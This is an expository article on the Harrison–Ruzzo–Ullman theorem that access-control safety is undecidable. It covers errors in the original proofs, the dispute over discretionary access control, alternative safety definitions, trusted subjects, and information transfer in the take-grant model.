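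Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's argument that every leak has a short proof contained a mistake, which Denning's textbook repeats. They assumed that deletions never help cause a leak. Tripunitara and Li gave a counterexample with one subject that holds the right r over itself, one command that removes r and another that enters it. Under the HRU definition, removing r and entering it again is a leak, but no leak is possible without the removal. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof by allowing for a few deletions, so the result still holds.

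When commands may contain several operations, even leaks can lack short proofs, because the shortest sequence that produces one may be extremely long. Suppose a single subject's rights to itself represent a thirty-digit binary number, with one right for "digit k is 0" and another for "digit k is 1". Thirty commands can make this number count upwards. Command k requires digit k to be 0 and all lower digits to be 1, and it sets digit k to 1 and the lower ones to 0. One further command enters a new right when every digit is 1. Starting from zero, the shortest sequence that leaks this right has 2³⁰ commands, more than a billion.

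Denning and colleagues asked whether an ingenious or lucky person could always find a proof shorter than a list of the commands. They proved that, for systems with a limited number of subjects and objects, some reasonable logical system has short proofs of safety if and only if PSPACE equals NP, and that the same holds for proofs of unsafety. Many researchers believe the two classes differ. If so, some bounded systems have no short proof either way. The odometer does have a short proof, because anyone who notices that its commands count upwards can show in a few lines that the leak will occur.

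## Misreadings on record and the replies to them

In October 1977, fourteen months after the HRU paper came out, Harrison and Ruzzo joined 25 other researchers in Atlanta for a three-day workshop on computer security. The organisers invited both theorists and people who built systems, and mixed their talks so that each group would hear the other. Robert Fabry, Harrison's colleague at Berkeley, gave a paper on what the decidability results meant. In his final report on the workshop, *Conference on Foundations of Secure Computation*, DeMillo (1978) described Fabry as a designer having trouble working out the theorem's consequences for real systems.

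The trouble was understandable. At the workshop, Harrison and Ruzzo proved that safety stays undecidable without deletion, while Timothy Budd and Richard Lipton presented an efficient way to decide safety for a wide variety of protection systems. These results are compatible, since they concern different families of systems, but a designer still had to work out which family his own system belonged to. In the published volume, DeMillo and David Dobkin remarked that a designer may still have an efficient test for his own system. The six commands around alice are an example, since one pass through the columns of the matrix is enough to answer any question about *read*.

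### A footnote in 2003

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) says in a footnote that the HRU paper is "often misunderstood" to mean that it is never possible to calculate, from the current permissions and the rules for changing them, a limit on who may ever obtain a permission. Miller and Shapiro replied that the paper shows one can design a set of rules for which the calculation is undecidable, and that doing so is "depressingly easy". They cited three protection systems with proofs of decidable safety, including the take-grant family, which has had a fast test since 1976.

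Their correction is accurate. Because it concerns a single set of rules, it is closer to the universal-machine result than to the main theorem. The phrase "depressingly easy" could mislead, though. Such rules are easy to design deliberately, because the translation from a Turing machine is mechanical, but this isn't evidence that designers often produce them by accident.

Miller and Shapiro's own model shows how simple rules can keep the calculation easy. In an object-capability system, a program can act on something only if it holds a reference to it. Alice can introduce Bob to Carol only by sending Bob a reference to Carol, so she must already hold references to both of them. A new program starts with only the references its creator supplies. Two groups of programs with no link between them can therefore never gain one, however many programs each group creates. If the current graph of references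 doesn't connect Bob to Carol, an analyst can conclude that he will never reach her, but a connection shows only that he might.

### The dispute over discretionary access control

Most operating systems use discretionary access control (DAC), in which the owner of a file decides who else may use it. In *A Layered Design of Discretionary Access Controls with Decidable Safety Properties* (2004), Solworth and Sloan set out to build a general DAC model in which safety would always be decidable.

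They divided an access-control design into three layers: a general model or language for writing rules, a particular policy in that language, and the initial set of users and files. A large retailer, for example, might buy the language from a vendor, write one policy for all its shops, and then enter each shop's staff and stock. In the HRU case, the language is the notation for commands, the policy is one set of commands, and the initial set is the starting matrix.

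Solworth and Sloan claimed that every published general model they knew of either could not express the full range of DAC policies or had an undecidable safety problem. They presented their own model as the first exception.

A year later Li and Tripunitara, who went on to find the gaps in the HRU proofs, replied in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* that the undecidability of safety in DAC was a myth. They suspected that the myth came from equating DAC with the HRU model, and they gave two reasons why the models are different.

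The HRU model includes systems that are not discretionary access control (DAC). Li and Tripunitara took their definition of DAC from a 1987 US government guide, in which whoever controls a resource decides what rights others have to it, and those rights change only when particular users initiate the change. But an HRU system can consist of a single command with no conditions, which anyone can run on anything, so nobody controls access to their own files.

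The other reason is that some DAC schemes do things no HRU command can. For example, a scheme may require every file to have exactly one owner, so when an administrator removes a user, all of that user's files must pass to someone else in the same step. No HRU command can do this, for the same reason that none can open a file to all subjects at once.

The theorem does not imply that safety in DAC is undecidable, because some HRU systems lie outside DAC and all the hard instances might be among them. The HRU proof gives no reason to think that any hard instances lie within DAC, since its commands are not a sharing policy. But neither of Li and Tripunitara's reasons proves that safety in DAC is decidable; they needed an algorithm to prove that.

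"Myth" is slightly unfair to Solworth and Sloan, whose claim was about general languages for writing policies. They knew that one can write a decidable policy in an undecidable language, and gave take-grant as an example. But they conclude in their abstract that their model now makes it possible to implement the standard DAC policies with decidable safety, which suggests that this was impossible before.

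They also misread the HRU results about deletion. They wrote that Harrison and colleagues, like some later researchers, had achieved decidability by forbidding the removal of rights, an operation DAC needs when a file changes owner. But the HRU algorithm for single-operation commands allows deletion, and Harrison and Ruzzo had proved in 1978 that banning deletion does not by itself make safety decidable.

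### The Graham–Denning scheme

Li and Tripunitara tested the claim about DAC on a scheme that Scott Graham and Peter Denning published in 1972, as far as they knew the first DAC scheme proposed. The scheme uses an access matrix whose rights include *own*, *control*, ordinary rights such as *read*, and a version of each ordinary right with a copy flag, such as *read\**. Someone who holds *read\** for a file may read it and pass *read* or *read\** on to others.

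Every subject has exactly one owner, except a special subject u at the top that has none. Ownership can never run in a circle, so from any subject a chain of owners leads up to u. A file may have several owners. The commands allow the following:

| Who acts | What they may do |
|---|---|
| anyone | create a file or a subject, and become its owner |
| a holder of *read\** to an object | give anyone *read* or *read\** to that object |
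| an owner of an object | give anyone *read* or *read\** to it, or take these rights away |
| an owner of a file | make someone else a joint owner, or destroy the file |
| the owner of a subject | hand it to a new owner, give someone *control* of it if nobody else has that, or destroy it and take over everything it owned |
| a subject with *control* of another | take away that subject's *read* and *read\** rights |

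The same commands exist for every other ordinary right.

This scheme has all three features that the HRU proof relies on, including unlimited creation. It also goes beyond the HRU model in two ways. One command checks that a right is absent, because nobody can gain *control* of a subject that someone else already controls. Another loops through everything a destroyed subject owned. Someone who judged the scheme by its features alone might expect its safety problem to be undecidable.

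### The algorithm on a small case

Li and Tripunitara asked whether a given subject can ever get a given right to a given object, which is a narrower question than the HRU one. The HRU question, whether *read* can enter any new cell, is as trivial here as in Sam and Joe's system. The analyst also lists trusted subjects, who never start a command themselves, although others may still act on them.

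Suppose Mia owns Raj, in the sense that she runs the account he works under, and Raj owns the file Budget. The top subject u owns Mia and Tom:

| | u | Mia | Raj | Tom | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | control | own | ∅ | own | ∅ |
| **Mia** | ∅ | control | own | ∅ | ∅ |
| **Raj** | ∅ | ∅ | control | ∅ | own |
| **Tom** | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | control | ∅ |

Can Tom ever get *read* to Budget, if the analyst trusts u and Raj but not Mia or Tom? The algorithm makes these checks in order and stops at the first that gives an answer:

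1. If the system has no such right as *read*, the answer is "safe". The same goes for any question about *control* of a file, because only subjects can have a controller. Neither applies here.
2. If Tom already holds *read* or *read\** to Budget, the answer is "unsafe". He holds neither.
3. If the analyst trusts every subject, nobody will change anything and the answer is "safe". But Mia and Tom may act.
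4. If Budget does not exist yet, the answer is "unsafe", because an untrusted subject could create it and give Tom *read*. It does exist.
5. If an untrusted subject holds *read\** to Budget, that subject can pass *read* to Tom and the answer is "unsafe". Nobody holds it.
6. If the chain of owners from Budget up to u contains an untrusted subject, the answer is "unsafe". The chain is Raj, then Mia, and the analyst does not trust Mia.

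If none of these checks gives an answer, the system is safe.

The algorithm therefore returns "unsafe", because Mia can destroy Raj, which makes her the owner of Budget, and then grant Tom *read*. Raj never does anything wrong, so an analyst who checked only whether the file's owner was trustworthy would miss this. Li and Tripunitara expected some readers to think safety in DAC is trivial because an untrusted owner can obviously give a file away. They replied that one or two such conditions are easy to spot, but it is not easy to list them all.

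If the analyst trusts Mia as well, only Tom can act, and the answer becomes "safe". Tom can create a million subjects and files, but he has no right to Budget to pass to them. A new subject starts with no rights to existing files and can receive them only from someone who could have given them to Tom directly, so the algorithm can ignore unlimited creation in a case like this. In the HRU proof, by contrast, each new subject gives the computation another tape cell.

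Li and Tripunitara proved that the algorithm is always correct. For every answer of "unsafe", they constructed a sequence of commands that gives the subject the right. They then used induction on the length of such a sequence to show that the algorithm returns "unsafe" whenever one exists.

The algorithm's running time is at worst proportional to the cube of the input size. A file can have at most as many owners as there are subjects, each chain of owners is at most that long, and the algorithm must compare each subject on a chain with the list of trusted subjects. For a thousand subjects, this means at most about a billion comparisons, which a laptop can do in seconds. Li and Tripunitara thought storing the chains of owners separately might make it faster.

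In a technical-report version of their paper, Li and Tripunitara also give an algorithm for the Griffiths–Wade scheme, on which most relational databases of the time based their access control. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the input size. The other DAC schemes that Solworth and Sloan had in mind were either special cases or minor extensions of Graham–Denning, so slight changes to the cubic algorithm would cover them. Li and Tripunitara concluded that nobody needed to invent new DAC schemes just to make safety decidable.

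### Solworth and Sloan's answer

Both sides set out their positions in *The DAC Controversy, from SRSP 2005, Invited Statements* (2005). Solworth and Sloan did not argue there that safety in the standard DAC schemes was undecidable. They said the HRU model could implement many protection systems, including many DAC systems, and must also be able to express something outside the standard DAC schemes. They restated their claim as one of priority, saying that their model was the first that could implement all the standard DAC schemes and also had a proof that its safety was decidable. So the two sides no longer disagreed about what the HRU theorem implies for DAC.

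The remaining disagreement was about whether Solworth and Sloan's model could implement DAC. In that model, every file has a label made up of a user's name and a tag. The named user owns the file, and the label determines which group may read it and which may write to it. Relabelling rules determine who may replace one label with another.

Li and Tripunitara tried to use this model to express a simple DAC scheme in which every file has exactly one owner, who can give the file away. They represented ownership by group membership and found that a file could end up with several owners or none. Solworth and Sloan replied that their own construction was different, with each file's label naming its owner. A file therefore always has exactly one owner, who gives it away by replacing the label with one that names somebody else.

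This answers the charge about several owners but raises another difficulty. As Li pointed out on a web page in May 2005, the label also determines who can read and write the file, so giving the file away may change everyone's access to it. In the scheme Solworth and Sloan were trying to express, changing the owner leaves the other rights unchanged. The recipient could prepare a label in advance that names the same groups, but the original scheme doesn't require this. The model also has no command to destroy a subject or a file. By Li's account, Solworth and Sloan regarded this as incompleteness rather than an error.

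### From "safety" to "security"

Many people meet the theorem in a textbook, where small changes of wording can make it sound much broader. The first edition of Matt Bishop's textbook, as O'Reilly reproduces it, says that security is undecidable "in the most general abstract case". The second edition says only "in the general case". Mathematicians take both phrases to mean that no single method works for every instance. But in everyday English "in general" means "usually", and without "abstract" readers have less reason to suspect the mathematical meaning. Harrison and colleagues also used "in general" when they introduced the result.

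The change from "safety" to "security" is older than the textbook. In 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder called their fast test for take-grant systems an algorithm "for deciding security". Fabry's workshop paper appeared in print with "System Safety" in its title, but DeMillo's report on the workshop lists it with "Systems Security". The change did little harm among specialists, who all knew that the question was about rights in a matrix. Bishop's chapter is consistent too, because it uses "security" for both the undecidable problem and the take-grant problem that has a fast test.

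Someone outside the field will probably think "security" includes stolen passwords and programming errors, which do not appear in the matrix. The word "safety" can also mislead a reader who knows only the slogan. People who call a system safe presumably mean that nobody can reach a file without its owner's agreement, as Harrison and colleagues remarked. But Harrison and colleagues thought that no system is safe in quite that sense, because owners often give rights away, so they settled for a weaker definition.

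### The price of a general rule language

People are right to cite the theorem as a warning to designers of policy languages. A company that sells such a language cannot know what rules its customers will write. If the language can express everything that HRU commands can, no checking program supplied with it can give the right answer for every policy they might write. Adding features will not help, because the HRU proof uses such simple ideas that, as Harrison and colleagues noted, it extends directly to more elaborate models. A designer who wants a complete checker has to restrict what the language can express.

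Solworth and Sloan's retailer shows why a language in which every policy has decidable safety is useful, even though safety in the standard DAC schemes is already decidable. Li and Tripunitara's algorithm works for the Graham–Denning scheme and its close relatives. A retailer that adds an unusual rule may end up with a scheme outside that family, and would then need a new algorithm and a new proof that it is correct. With Solworth and Sloan's kind of language, the vendor can develop one algorithm and prove it correct once for all customers. Designing such a language was a sensible goal, whatever the faults of their model and their case for it.

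Restricting a language to make safety decidable can limit the policies it can express. Solworth and Sloan did not know how to express limits on numbers in their language, such as a rule that at most two people may hold a certain post. They pointed out that two well-known role-based models could express things theirs could not, but had undecidable safety. They also discussed a model by Koch and colleagues in which safety is decidable if no step both adds and removes rights. That condition rules out a single command to move an employee from one group to another, because the employee would usually lose some rights and gain others at once.

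Designers still face this choice. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, by Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025), shows that under mild assumptions the safety problem is coNP-complete for a newer access-control model called next-generation access control. That makes it about as hard as the HRU problem for single-operation commands, where leaks have short proofs but safety probably does not always have one. A checker for this model can always finish in principle, and Tan and colleagues give an algorithm under further assumptions that they consider realistic.

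*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) draws a similar boundary for rules that restrict how AI agents use software tools. Suppose the rules can refer to two counters that go up and down, and can test whether either is at zero. A program with two such counters can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide, for every policy in this language, whether it ever forbids anything. This is about the most basic check a designer could want, since a policy that never forbids anything is probably a mistake.

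Banning counters that go down does not solve the problem if rules can compare one counter with another. If one counter records every increase and a second records every decrease, the difference between them behaves like a counter that goes both ways, and it is zero exactly when the two are equal. Four counters that only go up can therefore simulate the original two. The paper offers a restricted language that avoids this, partly by allowing rules to compare counters only with fixed numbers. This restriction allows a rule that an agent may send at most five emails, but excludes a rule that payments may never outnumber approvals, because that rule compares two counters.

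Another option is to keep the rule language but stop the untrusted party from changing the rules. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) does this for AI agents that negotiate over access to shared data. An agent may draft a policy, but only a separate subject may publish it, so nothing the agent does can change who has which rights. It is therefore decidable whether the agent can gain a right it was not granted, and the answer is always no. The paper calls this result shallow by design and says that it avoids undecidability "by removing an operator, not by restricting a model". It also says that the result covers authorisation but not influence. In one of its tests, with no filter in place, 75 of 90 single edits changed what the published rules permitted or required.

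## What counts as a leak, and who is trusted

Whether a system counts as safe depends on what the analyst regards as a new right and which subjects the analyst trusts. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman made a choice on each point, and later researchers disputed both. The theorem still holds if these choices change, but the answer for a particular system may be different.

### Two readings of "before"

Harrison and colleagues took the ambiguous "before" in their informal definition to mean just before the operation that enters the right. Tripunitara and Li preferred to read it as "in the starting configuration". The two readings disagree about the system that Tripunitara and Li used as a counterexample, in which a subject s loses a right r and regains it. It has two commands:

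```
command enterRight(p)
    enter r into (p, p)
end

command removeRight(p)
    delete r from (p, p)
end
```

At the start, s holds r to itself. Suppose removeRight(s) runs, followed by enterRight(s):

| Moment | Rights in the cell (s, s) |
|---|---|
| at the start | r |
| after removeRight(s) | ∅ |
| after enterRight(s) | r |

Under the HRU definition, the second command leaks r, so the starting configuration is unsafe. Yet nobody ever holds a right they lacked at the start, because the last matrix is identical to the first and the only other matrix the system can reach is empty.

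Tripunitara and Li call the HRU notion *leak safety* and the alternative *simple safety*. A starting configuration (S₀, O₀, P₀) is simple-unsafe for r if the commands can lead to some configuration (S, O, P) with a subject s and an object o for which

r ∈ P[s, o], and either s ∉ S₀ or o ∉ O₀ or r ∉ P₀[s, o].

The conditions on S₀ and O₀ cover cells that did not exist at the start. The two-command system is simple-safe but not leak-safe, but every leak-safe system is also simple-safe. New cells are always empty, so if r appears in a cell that did not hold it at the start, some operation must have entered it while it was absent, and that operation is a leak. A proof of leak safety is therefore also a proof of simple safety, but a leak does not prove that a system fails simple safety.

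Suppose a company suspends an employee's access to a file while she is on leave and restores it when she returns. Under the HRU definition the system has leaked a right, though few people would call it insecure. Simple safety does not count this as a leak, because she had access at the start. For the same reason, if the company dismisses her and removes her access, and she finds a way to get it back, an analysis that started before the dismissal will not detect the leak. To detect it, the analyst has to use the matrix after the dismissal as the starting configuration.

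### Six definitions

Both definitions concern whether r can appear anywhere in the matrix. A file's owner usually worries only about that file, or about one person's access to it. Tripunitara and Li therefore distinguished six kinds of safety. For each kind, the system is safe if the event in the column heading can never happen in the place named in the row heading.

| Place in the matrix | A command enters r where it was absent just before | A reachable configuration has r where the start did not |
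|---|---|---|
| any cell | (r)-leak-safety | (r)-simple-safety |
| any cell in the column of object o | (o, r)-leak-safety | (o, r)-simple-safety |
| the cell of subject s and object o | (s, o, r)-leak-safety | (s, o, r)-simple-safety |

For many systems the choice of row matters more than the choice of column. Both definitions in the top row make Sam and Joe's system trivially unsafe for *read*. A better question is whether Joe can ever read a particular file of Sam's. No command grants *own*, so Joe can get *read* to that file only through a command that names Sam as the owner. Joe will never be able to read the file unless Sam shares it.

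According to Tripunitara and Li, everyone who worked on safety after the HRU paper used some form of simple safety and assumed that Harrison and colleagues had too. Solworth and Sloan, for example, used the version for one subject and one object. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) adopts (r)-simple-safety as an intuitive and practically meaningful reading of the HRU question. Tan and colleagues credit Tripunitara and Li with resolving several ambiguities in the original definitions and call their work a direct inspiration.

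### Rights that last only during a command

The two definitions also disagree about a right that a command enters and then deletes, as the HRU paper's command for indirect reading does:

```
command IREAD(reader, holder, file)
    if read in (holder, file) and
       iread in (reader, holder)
    then enter read into (reader, file)
         delete read from (reader, file)
end
```

If the reader did not already hold *read*, this command leaves the matrix as it was. Simple safety depends only on the matrices between commands, so the command has no effect under that definition. It is still a leak under the HRU definition, which allows for data being copied out while the command runs.

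Counting such brief rights has an odd consequence when a command fails halfway. Harrison and colleagues gave an example themselves:

```
command ALPHA(X, Y, Z)
    enter r1 into (X, X)
    destroy subject X
    enter r2 into (Y, Z)
end
```

Suppose the system's only object is a subject, s, with no rights. All three parameters must then be s. The first operation gives s the right r1, and the second destroys s, which leaves no cell for the third to enter r2 into. The command can never finish, so the system never reaches a new configuration. Harrison and colleagues nevertheless classed this starting configuration as unsafe for r1 but safe for r2.

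A user can therefore exercise a right granted by a command that failed. Tripunitara and Li asked what a real system would do after such a failure. It could not leave the command half-finished, so it would have to restore the earlier matrix. But if the user had meanwhile written something to a file, it is unclear whether the system should undo that too. They knew of no access-control system that worked this way. The two versions of the HRU paper also describe failure differently. In the conference version, Harrison and colleagues wrote that the whole command does not run if an operation's requirements fail, but in the 1976 version they wrote only that the operation does not run.

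Tripunitara and Li also objected that the HRU definition doesn't allow several changes to the matrix to be made as one indivisible step. They are right that a subject can use a right partway through a command. But no other command can run until that one finishes, and the Turing machine proof relies on this when it creates and labels a new subject.

They concluded that Harrison and colleagues most likely meant simple safety. That is plausible for rights that a subject loses and regains, a case that Harrison and colleagues overlooked in one of their proofs. It is much less plausible for brief rights, which they deliberately counted as leaks and which their model of UNIX depends on. In that model, *read* is in the matrix only during a READ command, so under simple safety a system with those commands would always be safe for *read*, even after an owner had opened a file to everyone.

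An analyst who prefers simple safety can still deal with UNIX by asking about the "anyone may read" setting, which stays in the matrix. Another option, raised in Purdue University's lecture slides, is to split commands that are not really indivisible. One command would then enter *read* and another would delete it, so the matrix in between would count as a configuration. However, nothing in the model forces the second command to run, so the reader could keep *read* forever, or pass it on if another command allowed that. The analysis might therefore report problems that the real system does not have.

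### Errors in two of the arguments

Tripunitara and Li began to question the definition because they found two errors in the HRU paper. As far as they knew, nobody had reported either error in the thirty years since the paper appeared.

One is the mistake about deletions in the proof for single-operation systems. Harrison and colleagues argued that any deletion could be left out of the shortest sequence that ends in a leak, since the later commands would run just as before. The later commands would still run, but the last one may no longer leak anything, as happens when removeRight is left out of the two-command example. Tripunitara and Li found the same faulty argument in three textbooks.

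Their repair starts from the fact that a deletion can help only by clearing r out of the cell where the leak will happen. A shortest sequence therefore needs at most one deletion of a right. Alternatively, it may destroy the cell's subject or object, or both, and create them again, which also empties the cell. This makes the limit somewhat larger. For the earlier example of 3 rights, 5 subjects and 10 objects, the HRU formula gives

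3 × (5 + 1) × (10 + 1) + 1 = 199

commands, and the largest of Tripunitara and Li's limits works out at 286. Both grow only polynomially with the size of the system, so every leak still has a short proof. Under simple safety the original argument about deletions is sound, because putting r back into a cell that held it at the start does not count.

The other error is in a translation between two safety questions. Harrison and colleagues wanted to show that their general question could stand in for a question about one object, o₁. They added two new rights, called *mark* and *alarm* here, placed *mark* in the cell (o₁, o₁), and added a command:

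```
command DUMMY(s, o)
    if r in (s, o) and
       mark in (o, o)
    then enter alarm into (o, o)
end
```

Only o₁ has the mark, so they treated a leak of *alarm* anywhere as equivalent to a leak of r to o₁. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in this argument, two of which show that either leak can occur without the other. In the examples below, files are subjects, as in the UNIX model, so each file has a cell for the mark.

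DUMMY can raise a false alarm. Suppose Tom can already read the file Settings, and no command can change who can read it. The file is safe because nobody can gain *read* to it, but DUMMY finds both Tom's existing right and the mark, so it enters *alarm* immediately.

It can also miss a leak. Suppose Tom cannot read the file Settings, but one command lets anyone destroy any file, and another lets anyone create a file and get the *read* right to it. Tom can destroy Settings and create a new file with the same name, which he can read. The HRU model identifies objects only by name, so this counts as a leak of *read* to Settings. But the new file has no mark, so DUMMY never runs. Tripunitara and Li thought this case mattered in practice because programs often look up their configuration files by name. The Purdue University slides add that a UNIX user with write permission can replace a file this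 way without owning it.

Both flaws in the translation remain under simple safety, although Tripunitara and Li say in their 2006 report that they disappear. In the first example, nobody gains a right they lacked at the start, but DUMMY still enters *alarm*. In the second, Tom gains a right he lacked at the start, but *alarm* never appears.

Even a correct translation would not have shown that the question about one object is undecidable, because it starts from that question instead of from one already known to be undecidable. Tripunitara and Li therefore started from the general question and answered it by asking about single objects. An analyst asks about each existing object and then about one unused name, which is enough because the commands treat all unused names alike. The system that starts with alice and her file needs three questions. An algorithm that could answer such questions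 for every system would also decide (r)-leak-safety, which the HRU theorem rules out.

### All six questions are undecidable

Several researchers had cited the HRU paper for the claim that simple safety is undecidable, but Harrison and colleagues had proved this only for leak safety. Tripunitara and Li checked that the proof also works for simple safety. In the Turing machine construction, the right q_f appears nowhere at the start, and no command enters it and then deletes it. A leak of q_f therefore always leaves q_f in a new cell, so the two definitions agree here. They extended the result first to one object, then to one subject and one object, using the same method of asking a short list of narrower questions.

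A small addition to the Turing machine construction covers all six definitions at once. Give the first subject, s₁, an extra right *mark* to itself, and add this command:

```
command FINISH(x, y)
    if q_f in (x, x) and
       mark in (y, y)
    then enter win into (y, y)
end
```

Only s₁ ever has the mark, so *win* can enter only the cell (s₁, s₁). *Win* was not there at the start, and no command can remove it or destroy s₁. Under all six definitions, therefore, the system is unsafe for *win*, with s₁ as both subject and object, if and only if the machine reaches q_f. This construction essentially reuses the DUMMY command where none of its flaws can arise. It also closes the small gap in the original proof, because FINISH can run immediately when the machine's starting state is its final state.

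The definition therefore determines what no algorithm can always predict: whether a right appears briefly during a command, or whether it is in a new cell afterwards. The theorem is equally strong in both cases. But whether a given system is safe can depend on the definition, as in the two-command example, so anyone who claims that a system is safe should state which definition they are using.

### Trusted subjects

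Asking whether a file is safe is pointless if the answer is always that the owner could give it away. Harrison and colleagues therefore described a procedure for an owner considering giving someone a right. The owner enters the right in the matrix as a trial, deletes itself and any other subjects it trusts not to pass the right on, and then tests whether the right can leak.

They had little choice but to delete these subjects. An HRU command has parameters, but the model does not record who runs it, so an analyst cannot specify that Sam will not run a given command. Deleting Sam prevents every command that names him, since parameters must refer to subjects that exist, but this includes commands that other people could run on him or through him.

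Suppose Sam owns the file Payroll and is considering letting Nora, a manager, read it. Tom is Nora's assistant and has a right called *take* over her, which lets him copy her access to files. The system has the earlier CONFER_read command, which Sam would use, and one other:

```
command TAKE_read(taker, holder, file)
    if take in (taker, holder) and
       read in (holder, file)
    then enter read into (taker, file)
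end
```

With Nora's new right entered as a trial, the matrix is:

| | Sam | Nora | Tom | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | own |
| **Nora** | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | read |
| **Tom** | ∅ | take | ∅ | ∅ |

Sam trusts himself and Nora, but not Tom. Following the HRU procedure, he deletes both trusted subjects and tests what is left:

| | Tom | Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| **Tom** | ∅ | ∅ |

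Neither command can run, so the test classifies *read* as safe. But in the real system Tom can run TAKE_read(Tom, Nora, Payroll) and read the file. This is a leak under the HRU definition, and the configuration is simple-unsafe too, because *read* stays in Tom's cell. Sam was right to trust Nora, who never does anything, but Tom can still use her as an intermediary.

Li and Tripunitara called the HRU treatment incorrect for this reason. Their analysis, used earlier for Mia and Raj, keeps trusted subjects in the matrix and rules out only the commands that those subjects start. Each command must therefore identify who starts it, so Li and Tripunitara made that subject the first parameter. With *taker* as the first parameter here, the analysis correctly finds that Tom can get *read*. In the earlier case, deleting Raj would have deleted the link through which Mia can take over Budget.

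Deleting trusted subjects can hide a leak but cannot create a false one, because anything the remaining subjects can do in the smaller matrix they can also do in the full one, if necessary by choosing different names for what they create. If the HRU procedure reports a leak, the leak is therefore real, but if it reports safety, the owner may be in Sam's position. For a security test, missing a leak is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Handling trusted subjects correctly still does not make the general problem decidable, because the list of trusted subjects may be empty.

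The objection goes back to Li, Winsborough and Mitchell, whose *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (2003) covers systems where several parties state who belongs to which role. The paper treats the statements of trusted parties as fixed because an organisation can rerun the analysis before it changes its own rules. Until then, it only needs to know what outsiders could do.

They also allowed degrees of trust. An analyst can fix some of a party's roles and leave others open, and can specify separately whether a role may gain members and whether it may lose them. In their example, a system administrator gives access to all managers and to any employee a manager chooses. The personnel department decides who is a manager or a programmer, and both count as employees. Alice is the only manager, and Bob and Carl are programmers. The analyst wants to know whether Eve, an outsider, can ever get access.

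Eve can get access by becoming a manager if the personnel department may still appoint managers. If the analyst fixes the list of managers but not the list of programmers, the department can hire Eve as a programmer, and Alice can then give her access. If both lists are fixed, Eve can never get access. Alice can still choose anyone she likes, but her choice has no effect unless that person is an employee. Li and colleagues also asked whether everyone who ever gets access will be on a given list, which fits an owner's concern better than any of the six questions above. With both lists fixed, the answer is yes for the list of Alice, Bob and Carl.

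## Rights in a table and security in practice

All the definitions so far concern rights in a matrix. People who rely on a system care more about who can read or change their data, and whether they can still access it themselves. An analysis of rights can mislead them by flagging sharing they wanted or missing disclosures they did not want.

### False alarms and false comfort

Suppose Alice owns a file, Plan, and may give her colleague Bob the *read* right because he needs it for his work. The system is then unsafe under all six definitions in the previous section, because none of them depends on what Alice wants. The analyst can declare Alice trusted, but that also removes every other warning about her. Whether or not the analyst does this, the analysis can't express the rule that Alice may share Plan with colleagues but not with competitors.

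Harrison and colleagues themselves said that leaks are "not necessarily 'bad'", so a careful analyst can allow for false alarms like this one.

Missed disclosures are a more serious problem. Suppose Alice may read Payroll and send messages to Bob, who has no rights to the file:

| | Alice | Bob | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | ∅ | send | read |
| **Bob** | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |

Alice reads the Payroll file and sends Bob a copy. Both steps use rights she already holds, so the access matrix does not change. Even if an analyst has correctly shown that Bob can never gain the *read* right to Payroll, Bob now knows what the file contains. Matt Bishop points out in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that many security policies aim to prevent the unauthorised release of information, not only the acquisition of rights to it.

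The temporary *read* rights in the HRU model of UNIX do not help here, because they record only who reads a file directly, and Bob never reads Payroll.

A disclosure need not involve anyone like Alice who intends it. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which on an ordinary operating system runs with all the access of the person who starts it. The game could search that person's email and sell what it finds without breaking any access rule. If the subjects in the matrix are users, the game has no row of its own.

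Security also depends on whether the machine enforces the matrix. Good (1986), in *The Foundations of Computer Security*, observed that proving a system keeps its matrix in proper form does not help much if nothing enforces the matrix. The HRU model assumes enforcement, so a proof of safety does not rule out a programming error that lets Bob read Payroll without the right to do so.

### Transfer by right and transfer in effect

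Researchers noticed the problem of copies early. In *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, Bishop and Snyder (1979) distinguished two ways a user can get the information in a file. In a *de jure* transfer (by right), the user acquires the right to read the file and then reads it. In a *de facto* transfer (in effect), the user gets the information, usually with someone's help, without necessarily acquiring that right.

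They worked in the take-grant model, which represents rights as labelled arrows between subjects and objects. Besides *read* and *write*, it has *take*, which lets a subject copy any right that another holds, and *grant*, which lets a subject pass its own rights to another.

In their example, Abel holds the *take* right over Baker, who can read File 2. Abel takes Baker's right to read the file and reads it, which is a transfer by right. Baker also shares a mailbox with Charlie, who can read File 3. At Baker's request, Charlie copies File 3 into the mailbox and Baker reads it there, which is a transfer in effect. Abel can combine the two methods by taking Baker's right to read the mailbox and reading the copy of File 3, though Charlie may have believed that only Baker would see it.

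A copy of File 3 is less useful to Baker than the right to read the file. As Bishop and Snyder note, Baker depends on Charlie to make the copy complete and accurate, and the copy does not include later changes to the file.

They described transfers in effect with four rules, each of which lets x learn what z contains or knows:

| Rule | Existing rights | How the information moves |
|---|---|---|
| post | x can read y, and z can write to y | z leaves it in y, where x reads it |
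| pass | y can read z and write to x | y copies it from z to x |
| spy | x can read y, and y can read z | x watches y read it |
| find | z can write to y, and y can write to x | z gives it to y, who passes it on |

These rules combine into longer chains. Bishop and Snyder proved that, if rights stay fixed, p can learn the contents of q exactly when p can read q directly or a suitable chain of at least two links joins them. In each link, either the node nearer p is a subject that can read the other, or the node nearer q is a subject that can write to the other. Two files in a row break the chain because each link needs a subject to move the data. A program can search for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph.

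Checking the two kinds of transfer separately is not enough. Consider this arrangement, which adds names to one of Bishop and Snyder's examples:

Ann ←*grant*— Ben —*read*→ Notice ←*write*— Cara —*take*→ Dan —*read*→ Report

Ann can never acquire the right to read Report, because no series of takes and grants connects her to Dan. She also cannot learn its contents while rights stay fixed, because she cannot read anything and nobody can write to her. But if Ben grants her *read* to Notice and Cara takes *read* to Report from Dan, Cara can copy Report into Notice and Ann can read it there. Bishop and Snyder also gave a test for such combined transfers, which likewise runs in time proportional to the size of the graph.

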